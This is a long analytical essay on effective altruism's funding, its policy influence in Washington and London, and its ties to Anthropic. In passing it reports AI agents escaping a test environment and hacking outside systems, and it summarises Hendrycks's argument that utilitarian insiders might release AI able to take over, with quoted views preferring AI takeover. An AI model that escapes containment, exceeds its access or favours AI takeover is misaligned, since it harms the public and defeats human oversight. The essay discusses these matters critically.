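News reports can also make insiders look like independent voices. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". Christiano is a respected researcher, but he was also among the people forum users named most often in 2022 when asked whose judgement they trusted on AI timelines. A reader who treats his warning as independent support for the movement's view would therefore be counting some of that view twice.

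### The public

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an earlier YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, from October 2025. In that poll, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought people were at least somewhat likely to lose control of it.

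Forlini suggests that hostility to AI has grown since the Trump administration began attacking the movement. The polls can't establish that, because the answers depend on how the question is worded. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster might well call it a moderate risk but would hardly call it likely. The 2025 poll shows that the worry was already common before that autumn's headlines.

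Some respondents to the *Politico* poll were probably repeating warnings they had just heard. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported the researcher's warning on 9 September, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. A week later, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the poll and described it as following warnings from industry figures.

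Public opinion is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. On the forecasting tournament's short-term questions, educated members of the public did far worse than both superforecasters and specialists. The polls matter more for politics, because they make it hard to portray fear of AI as an obsession confined to one movement.

### Informed and independent

People who know the case for AI risk well have mostly learned it from writers, courses or organisations close to effective altruism. Those who have never come across these sources can answer independently, but their answer is often little more than a first impression, as with the researchers in the AI Impacts survey who had hardly thought about the subject.

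AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same systems improve, so even those with no link to the movement are not independent of each other. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, the 2,778 people in the AI Impacts survey would be worth about five independent advisers, the same as the hundred people in the earlier example.

The superforecasters come closest to being both informed and independent. Few had been to the movement's meetups, they had forecast well on other subjects, and they had four months to read the specialists' best arguments. They ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction they considered, but gave it a far lower probability than the movement's leaders do. They made those forecasts before ChatGPT existed, and AI has since improved much faster than they expected.

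## Critics who say a funded network manufactures alarm

Agreement from outsiders counts for much less if the movement's donors paid for it. Some critics say that a few wealthy people fund congressional staff, think-tank reports, news stories and open letters, and that the public mistakes the result for many separate warnings. Journalists made this charge in 2023 about policy advice in Washington and London, and the Trump administration based a political campaign on it in September 2026.

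### Policy fellows in Washington

In October 2023 the news site Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and each of his three main allies on AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose committee had recently published plans to license AI.

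The federal Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a nonprofit to pay people who work temporarily in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the fellowship that has drawn most of the criticism. Open Philanthropy started the programme and recommended $2.87 million for its 2022 cohort.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, described its fellowship program in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part time for about ten weeks, and then they and the host offices choose each other. Horizon pays most of them $105,000 a year for one or two years. Zwetsloot called the relationship with Open Philanthropy "really hands-off". He said Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes.

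Horizon gave a similar answer in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, adding that its fellows and its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. The placements support the claim about fellows. Horizon had placed nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited some.

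The reply about donors is much weaker. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* uses tax filings to list about $11.98 million in gifts to the institute for 2023. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.84 million of that, or 99%. The list may be incomplete, but only very large missing gifts would change that share much.

It is harder to establish what the fellows achieved for their funder. The Washington Examiner found two fellows whose published profiles mention export controls on advanced chips, a policy that many effective altruists support. One had worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other for the government bureau that administers the controls. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow while his office was helping write letters about Nvidia's business in China. He then introduced a bill to give American customers priority over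 foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

National security hawks also favour export controls, so Banks might have done the same without a fellow. Comparing offices that hosted fellows with similar offices that didn't would be more informative, but neither Lazzaro nor the Washington Examiner does this.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considers it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. His objection does not depend on proving that the funder influenced them. Rules against conflicts of interest exist partly because outsiders can rarely show what an official would otherwise have done.

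The programme's effects may also outlast the fellowships. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's annual review, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reports that Horizon's programmes had helped more than 150 people move into technology policy by the end of 2025.

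Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of that year's fellowship. But fellows have more direct access, because they already work in the offices where lobbyists have to ask for meetings.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

There is better evidence of influence at RAND, a large think tank that advises the US government. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, has long had ties to effective altruism. In 2023, Open Philanthropy made two gifts to RAND for Matheny to spend at his discretion. The first was $5.5 million, which he put towards a training programme and a research fund for technology policy. Open Philanthropy explained that his earlier work on technology and security, including at the White House, had impressed it. The second gift was $10.5 million, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation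 — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates it to October 2023. Open Philanthropy later gave another $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in a letter to Matheny that RAND had played an outsized part in writing the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz wrote that Matheny had said days before the signing that RAND was helping the White House. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section containing the reporting rules. The order also included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress that September.

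RAND said it had made initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. It also said that Matheny had no role in writing the order and that its researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. Even on RAND's account, a think tank that had received money from Open Philanthropy helped shape a major AI policy.

RAND may have given the same advice without the money. The larger gift came in the month of the signing, too late to have paid for much of the drafting, and Matheny already had ties to the movement. Open Philanthropy probably gave more resources to people who agreed with it. Cruz's letter also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, when its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

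People outside the movement disagreed about how much it had affected Washington. An anonymous biosecurity researcher told Politico that the funders had carried out "an epic infiltration". Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that officials had been working on AI long before effective altruists arrived, and he rejected the idea that anyone had duped them. Beall's company takes no philanthropic money, though it sells AI education and testing to governments. Marek Posard, a researcher at RAND, did not find the movement's beliefs "particularly helpful" but said that RAND's mix of people and disciplines would keep anyone from pushing an ideology there.

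### The British taskforce

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, a government body working on the most capable AI systems, faced similar criticism in the same month. The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit, examined the taskforce's members in *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), published in Byline Times. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two expert researchers, had received about $2.3 million from the movement's organisations, though the article does not say how much of this paid for research. Paul Christiano, another member, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

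The government had said that all appointments would follow its normal policy on conflicts of interest, but it did not reply when The Citizens asked what that meant in practice. The public had good reason to know about these financial and professional ties. However, the investigation did not identify any decision that they had changed, and it also found ties to the AI industry. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, had co-founded an investment firm whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. The movement's funding has also not stopped Krueger from openly criticising AI safety researchers for avoiding ordinary academic conferences.

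### The campaign of September 2026

Many of the 2023 critics feared that talk of long-term catastrophe would distract Congress from regulating technology companies now. In 2026 the Trump administration made nearly the opposite complaint, that the movement wanted too much regulation and would let China overtake the United States.

The campaign followed warnings from inside the industry. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post received more than 100 million views, according to Fortune (2026). The heads of several AI companies also called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies. Trump dismissed the fear of AI as a hoax.

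The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, according to Forlini. In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) describes how the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy.

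David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said organisations linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He had already used the phrase in November 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported his claim that public distrust of AI came from a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. He named Sam Bankman-Fried as one of the funders. By then Bankman-Fried was in prison, and his Future Fund had been defunct for three years.

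A memo attacking the movement began circulating in the White House in the week of 21 September. Axios obtained a copy, and *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author is a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House. The AFP report that eNCA published in November is therefore misleading in calling it "a White House memo".

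The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". This is partly fair, because the movement does pay for a route from student groups to jobs in AI safety. But many people were worried about AI before they entered that route, and others have taken it without expecting doom. In the memo, the adviser also accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Effective altruists do count a foreigner's wellbeing as much as a citizen's, and some fund work on shrimp welfare. Giving foreigners equal weight is different from putting them first, although it does conflict with an America First policy.

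The movement was also a convenient target. Forlini notes that about 70% of respondents to the movement's 2024 survey leaned left, and that most were male, white and highly educated.

### The Stanford Review's investigation

The most detailed version of the charge is Wang (2026), *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published on 29 October 2026 in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper. Wang alleges that a network of effective altruists exploited a hack by OpenAI's agents, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Coxon's resignation in a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated AI slowdown.

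On 21 July OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental agents had escaped from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to systems on the internet. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the hack as a reason. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a revised AI bill the same day. Wang points out that Anthropic ranks first or second among the contributors to each man's campaign. Such rankings usually combine donations from a company's employees and its political committee. They may mean that people at Anthropic liked the two congressmen, but they don't show that anyone planned the bills together. The hack also gave both men an obvious reason to act quickly.

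The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on 28 July. In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down later, which they said the world currently lacks. Wang describes the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down, which is broader than what the employees requested.

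Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, openly gave the letter organisational support. Wang connects them to effective altruism through their funders and through Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler. Some of these links are much stronger evidence than others.

| Link that Wang reports | What it is evidence of | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode | A funder close to the movement helps pay for one of the letter's backers | Strong for shared funding |
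| Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024–25 | Recent work for one of the movement's funders | Moderate |
| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | A current professional tie | Weak |
| Hedley spoke at EA Global in 2016 and has had a forum account since 2015 | A long-standing interest in the movement | Weak |
| Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist | A past job | Weak |
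| Adler donated to a political committee that gets most of its money, indirectly, from Anthropic | Some shared political aims | Weak |
| Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund | Nothing about the letter, since the fund collapsed before Hedley joined Longview | None |

Grants are the strongest of this evidence because they give recipients a reason to keep the donor happy. A past job creates no such incentive, and a forum account shows little because anyone can open one. The tie to the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't fit the theory well, since the institute ran the tournament in which superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at only 0.38%.

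Even a grant does not show that the donor planned the letter. Evidence of that would include messages between the people involved, a shared plan, or payments that depended on gathering signatures. Wang's reporting on Hedley and Adler covers only jobs, donations and public appearances. Every open letter has an organiser, and the two nonprofits said they had helped with this one.

It is more useful to ask whether the signatories already held the view. They include John Schulman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientists of Thinking Machines and OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. None of them needs a grant from Coefficient, and their companies compete with each other. Some signatories may have absorbed the movement's ideas from colleagues, but that would not mean that donors coordinated them.

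Coxon's resignation adds little to the critics' case. *Fortune* notes that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and that the main differences this time were the size of the audience and the political mood. The post could have spread because of organised promotion or because the public was anxious after a summer in which AI agents had hacked several companies, and the number of views is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

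### One voice that looks like many

The charge is more persuasive when it doesn't allege a conspiracy. Suppose a senator hears from a policy fellow that people might lose control of AI, then reads the same claim in a think-tank paper, a newspaper story and a letter from a campaign group. If the same donors paid for all four, partly because they liked the recipients' views, the senator should count them as far fewer than four independent sources, even if everyone involved is honest.

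All four kinds of funding exist. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes the funding for journalism, a fellowship at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism that places reporters at outlets including Bloomberg, the *Guardian* and NBC News and pays their salaries. The center's donors include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Since Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, overlaps like this are probably common.

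Little of this money is secret. Open Philanthropy published its grants to Horizon and RAND, and Encode names its supporters on its website. But few people who come across an argument in a news story or a hearing will search a foundation's grants database. Naming the main funder in the story or testimony would take almost no effort and would solve much of this problem.

Common funding also does not guarantee a common message. Some Horizon fellows have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI and heavy regulation, according to the Washington Examiner. *Transformer*, whose main funder is Coefficient, published the article criticising the field's insularity. Donors may decide which worried people are heard, but they did not cause OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

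### The other side's money

Opponents of AI regulation have funders too, and some of those funders would lose money if the rules became stricter. The *New York Post* quoted Nathan Leamer, who heads a group called Build American AI, attacking a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* connects that group to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It also reports that more than 80 influencers have probably received money to share articles that mostly favour the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not mention payment. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies, so its findings deserve the same caution as Wang's.

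The same *New York Post* article promoted a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, which claimed that a network centred on Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the article deceptive, apparently because only about $611 million of that, roughly a tenth, went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. Coefficient has also spent heavily on global health, so much of the rest probably paid for things like malaria nets.

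Money from the industry also reaches Democrats. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that the Searchlight Institute, which urges the party to regulate AI more lightly, had not disclosed that a major donor with a stake in Nvidia sat on its board. *The Influence Machine* describes a campaign against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who supports AI safety rules, on which one political committee spent more than $4.4 million. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, backed the committee's wider network.

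Sacks, whose phrase the administration's allies adopted, made his career investing in technology companies. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) calls the alliance between Trump's supporters and Silicon Valley a "marriage of convenience". A reader who discounts a safety researcher because of a grant should also discount these critics because of their investments. Undisclosed payments for individual posts deceive readers more directly than a grant that anyone can look up.

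### How the movement replied

In response, Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that the movement could explain them better. He agreed that AI safety currently gets more emphasis than any other cause but said it would be false to equate it with effective altruism. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, welcomed the movement's lack of a leader or spokesperson but admitted that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". An attendee at the October EA Global conference in New York called the movement "values-based" rather than "identity-based".

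These replies correct the idea that a single organisation gives orders, but a movement with no leader can still depend on a few donors. The memo places Anthropic's leaders among the movement's founders, but they have denied being effective altruists.

Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose work inspired the movement's founders, was much angrier. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), he contrasts the lives saved through GiveWell's recommendations with the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid, and calls the attacks bad faith. Saving lives with malaria nets is a good answer to the claim that effective altruists do not care about people, but it does not address the criticism about who pays for AI policy advice.

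Singer's other, more relevant argument is that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not follow people's wishes, and that the recent hacks proved them right. The hacks support that specific warning, though they are far from an attempt to take over the world. Singer says he is not a "doomer" and thinks AI can go well. He also credits effective altruists with inspiring the leaders of AI companies to call for slower progress. He means this as praise, but he concedes some of what the critics allege about the movement's reach.

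### Whether the attacks changed public opinion

The campaign made the movement better known. The *New York Post* called it a "wacky cult", and the *Daily Caller*, a conservative website, called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". According to Singer, *The Economist* put effective altruism on its cover in October as "this century's biggest idea". Robinson said the scrutiny had made people curious, and saw it as a chance to open up.

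It is unclear whether people now like the movement more or less. Singer cites *The Economist* for the finding that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it. That group excludes everyone who had never heard of it or knew only the insults, and people who take the trouble to learn about a movement may be friendlier to it from the start. This is also a single result, and a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after September to show a change.

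More polling covers AI itself, and it shows no sign that the attacks made people less afraid. The *Politico* poll that found most Americans worried came out during the campaign. Singer cites another poll in which more than two-thirds of respondents were concerned about how fast AI is developing. Politicians had not split neatly along party lines. Curi and Caputo describe AI safety as a bipartisan concern and also found critics of effective altruism among Democrats. One such critic, a donor with money in an AI company, called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous".

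## Critics who say the movement is too close to AI companies

President Trump's allies accuse effective altruists of trying to hold the AI industry back, but other critics accuse them of helping to build it. The movement's donors gave money to OpenAI and invested in Anthropic, its members took jobs at both, and some of them became very rich when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Several of these critics fear AI at least as much as effective altruists do.

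### OpenAI and the limits of a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, which would give it some influence over how a leading developer handled safety.

The announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Disclosing these ties let readers see the conflict of interest but did not remove it.

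Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision had ties to the movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of Effective Ventures, the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

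Longterm Wiki's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy, effective altruism* summarises a Semafor article that presented Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI as a clash between directors aligned with the movement and a chief executive focused on growth. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said instead that the board dismissed Altman because he had withheld information from it and misled it. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI blamed a breakdown of trust and found that concerns about product safety had not caused the decision.

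The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which gave them a financial reason to want him back. Open Philanthropy had hoped that a board seat would bring influence, and his return is the best evidence that a seat may bring little once staff and investors have a lot of money at stake.

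### Anthropic's investors and staff

The Amodeis left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, in April 2022, and his companies supplied about $500 million of the $580 million raised. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold the stake for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors, so the movement gained nothing from the investment. Moskovitz reportedly moved his own stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. That limits his personal gain, but he is the largest donor to AI safety and still has a philanthropic interest in Anthropic's success.

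The movement's ties to Anthropic's staff are just as close. Karnofsky, who married Daniela Amodei, joined the company in January 2025. Amanda Askell, who leads the team that works on the personality of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was once married to William MacAskill. Anthropic also has a trust that can choose some of its directors and whose members own no shares in the company. The first five trustees, announced in 2023, included Christiano, RAND's Jason Matheny and Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism.

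Anthropic's leaders have nevertheless distanced themselves from effective altruism. Curi and Caputo report that Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member, and that Askell called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization". Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she was no expert on it and thought the term a bit outdated.

Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, contrasts these statements with evidence of earlier ties to the movement. A *New York Times* investigation traced Dario Amodei's involvement to 2008. In 2010 he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group that fought tuberculosis in adults or to one that vaccinated African children. He leaned towards the first because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, though he later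 changed his mind. In 2017 Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky said on their wedding website that they were "both excited about effective altruism". Other founders of Anthropic reportedly took a strong interest in the movement when they shared a house in San Francisco.

The denials may be accurate about what the founders call themselves today, but Anthropic has a substantial connection with the movement, despite the impression the *Wired* interview may give. Dario Amodei said in 2023 that he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Anthropic's leaders have had good reason to play the connection down, first because of Bankman-Fried's fraud and then because a memo circulating in the White House used it against them.

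### How much money could reach the movement

Before Anthropic went public, the critic Émile Torres predicted in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that "billions and billions of dollars" would flow to effective altruism as a result. The offering, on 19 November 2026, raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion and was the largest ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter.

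Much of the new wealth is already promised to charity. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) notes that Dario Amodei wrote in January that the founders had each pledged 80% of their wealth and that staff had pledged shares worth billions. According to a TechCrunch headline that Shultz links to, the offering could deliver $156 billion to charity. That is roughly a tenth of the company's initial value, and a rough calculation suggests it is plausible. If the seven founders owned 1.5% each, their shares would be worth about $158 billion, and 80% of that is $126 billion before counting employees' pledges.

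We can only guess how much of this would go to the movement's causes, such as AI safety, global health and farm animals. Some Anthropic employees have reportedly said they will give to organisations linked to effective altruism, but many of the company's staff have no tie to the movement. The table starts from $156 billion and assumes that donors spread their gifts over ten years.

| Case | Pledged money that donors actually give | Share for the movement's causes | Total | Per year |
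|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 10% | $6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Middle | 70% | 30% | $33 billion | $3.3 billion |
| High | 100% | 60% | $94 billion | $9.4 billion |

Even the low total is close to the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving and its predecessor had given away by September 2026. The middle case would provide more each year than all AI safety funders and GiveWell together expect to give in 2026. These sums depend on the share price, which fell below the offer price within a week but was about 45% above it by 4 December, according to *Fortune* (December 2026).

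*Reflections on Anthropic and EA* recalls how sudden wealth affected the movement during its last boom, when excitement about FTX's money drowned out people who thought the movement was lowering its standards. About six months before FTX collapsed, the author, a member of the movement, drafted but never published a post criticising the movement's enthusiasm for a congressional candidate, Carrick Flynn, and warning that one bad news story could ruin its reputation.

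### Williams and Hendrycks on handing over the future

On the day of the share offering, the online magazine AI Frontiers published the most direct statement of this criticism. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too open to letting AI inherit the future, and concludes that humanists should take the lead instead.

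The two complaints are separate, because a member could want people to stay in charge forever or welcome a world run by machines, whether or not they own Anthropic shares. The conclusion also depends on the ties changing what members do and on somebody else being able to do the job better. Any new leaders would have to replace Moskovitz and Tuna's money or accept some of the ties that Williams objects to.

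Two months earlier, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had made a fuller case in the same magazine. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) is about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, no matter who enjoys it.

1. If AI systems could be conscious and very happy, a universe full of them might contain far more wellbeing than a universe full of people. A strict utilitarian would then have to prefer the first.
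2. People with roots in effective altruism, which Hendrycks calls "utilitarian-aligned", hold influential jobs at Anthropic. They have also preferentially hired fellow utilitarians elsewhere, and now lead work on AI alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
3. None of these people has to want human extinction. They might hope to reserve part of the future for humanity, but nobody can control the outcome that precisely. If guaranteeing human survival meant giving up the chance of vast AI wellbeing, some of them might accept the risk.
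4. Suppose the public voted to keep people in control of every part of society. Utilitarians who expected AI to make better decisions could see the vote as a terrible mistake and release systems able to take over.
5. The government should therefore treat utilitarianism inside AI companies as an "insider threat". Once AI can do most AI research, companies will depend less on these employees, and the government can block their influence.

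Hendrycks does find people who hold something like these views. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson, who wrote several of Open Philanthropy's forecasts, has written that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". But as Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI with a single person who seizes the world, not with a democracy. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, guesses that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. His guess covers the whole profession and does not show how many of those people are effective altruists.

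The third step is the weakest. People can accept MacAskill's definition of effective altruism without being utilitarians, and most of the movement's work on AI aims to prevent the loss of control that Hendrycks fears. A utilitarian also has a strong reason to oppose a takeover by a system with arbitrary goals, since it might not care about the wellbeing of anyone, including other AIs. Hendrycks has a stronger point about the logic, because the longtermist arithmetic works whether or not the future lives are human.

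Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, under which people care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. A parent may put their own child far ahead of a stranger, and humanity may put itself ahead of AI. The same principle would weaken the case for sending money to strangers in distant countries, which was effective altruism's original focus.

*The Prophet from Missouri* (2025) reports that critics have pointed to the $6.6 million he received from effective altruist organisations and to his role as an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He attacked the movement despite this funding. xAI competes with Anthropic, which is a reason to check his claims about Anthropic, though most of them concern public facts.

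### Generosity and self-interest

Shultz, a journalist, and Kathleen Stock, a philosopher, care more about what wealth does to people who think they are unusually good at using it than about who inherits the universe. Shultz argues that effective altruists believe they understand the present and the future better than everyone else, and so know best where their money should go. In practice, Shultz says, they accumulate money and give some of it to causes they like, as other rich people do. Shultz treats Bankman-Fried as the extreme case of a movement that helps people in technology rationalise their hubris.

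A former Anthropic employee recalls a job interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes, unsure whether the job depended on his answer. If other interviewers asked the same question, Anthropic would have selected people who shared the movement's giving habits or were willing to say they did.

She then argues that utilitarianism makes self-deception easy, because almost any comfort can count as a means to the general good. A mansion might attract rich donors, who might fund good causes. By the same reasoning, an Anthropic employee could sincerely believe that whatever helps Anthropic helps the world, because its success pays for safety research and malaria nets, and could become richer by believing it.

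Neither argument shows that the donations are fake. A founder who gives away 80% of $20 billion keeps $4 billion but still donates $16 billion. However, a large pledge removes only part of the conflict of interest, because someone who plans to give everything away still wants the shares to be worth more, and may feel less guilty about wanting it.

### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Carlsmith accepts much of the case against working at an AI company, but he candidly defends doing so in the essay announcing his departure from Open Philanthropy. He explains there why he was joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

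He gives several reasons. The work suits a philosopher, and it becomes more important as AI systems gain influence. He had written about AI companies from a distance and wanted to see how they operate. He also thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, because a leading developer can do things that outsiders can't. It can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger, set an example for other companies and lend credibility to calls for regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

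His doubts take up much of the essay. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in the disaster. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He believes the benefits do not justify the risk, and that the only viable excuse for building superintelligence is that somebody else would build it anyway. He writes that in a wiser world, no company would be allowed to try.

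Carlsmith also describes how working at Anthropic might change him. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, though he can write freely about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. His colleagues might draw him towards their views. By joining, he also adds to the concentration of safety researchers in one company, which he considers a real problem. When a reader asked why he would take shares, he agreed that they created a real conflict of interest, especially for people who influence decisions about safety. He planned to accept them for the time being, partly to donate and partly for his own security and his family.

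An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said the value of the shares had a tiny effect on their judgement compared with colleagues, status and the wish to avoid hurting people. That may be true, but it is hardly reassuring, because refusing the shares would leave the other influences in place.

Carlsmith's case depends heavily on what Anthropic does when safety costs it money. He says he is wary of any argument that relies on the company making such a sacrifice. In 2022 Dario Amodei said Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art, because safety researchers need them, but should not race ahead. Anthropic has since become one of the leading AI companies. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to halt deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to a blog post written by an AI (Parallax, 2026, *Three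 Trustees With No Equity Refused the Pentagon. Now Shareholders Are Next*).

Others have weighed Anthropic's benefits against its faults. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong post, CA23 (2026) grants that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices, but still calls its strategy deeply flawed. CA23 argues that Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to do alignment research, but that the lead would probably last less than a month. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking stands that hurt its own interests and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he thinks that culture is still inadequate.

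### Do the ties make members understate the danger?

Alarming statements about AI are easier to find at Anthropic than reassuring ones. If industry money led people to play down the danger, those with the most to lose should be the most reassuring. Shultz notes that the company warned in its filing for the share offering that AI might end the world. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher gave that figure in September for the next ten years. Carlsmith's estimate is similarly alarming.

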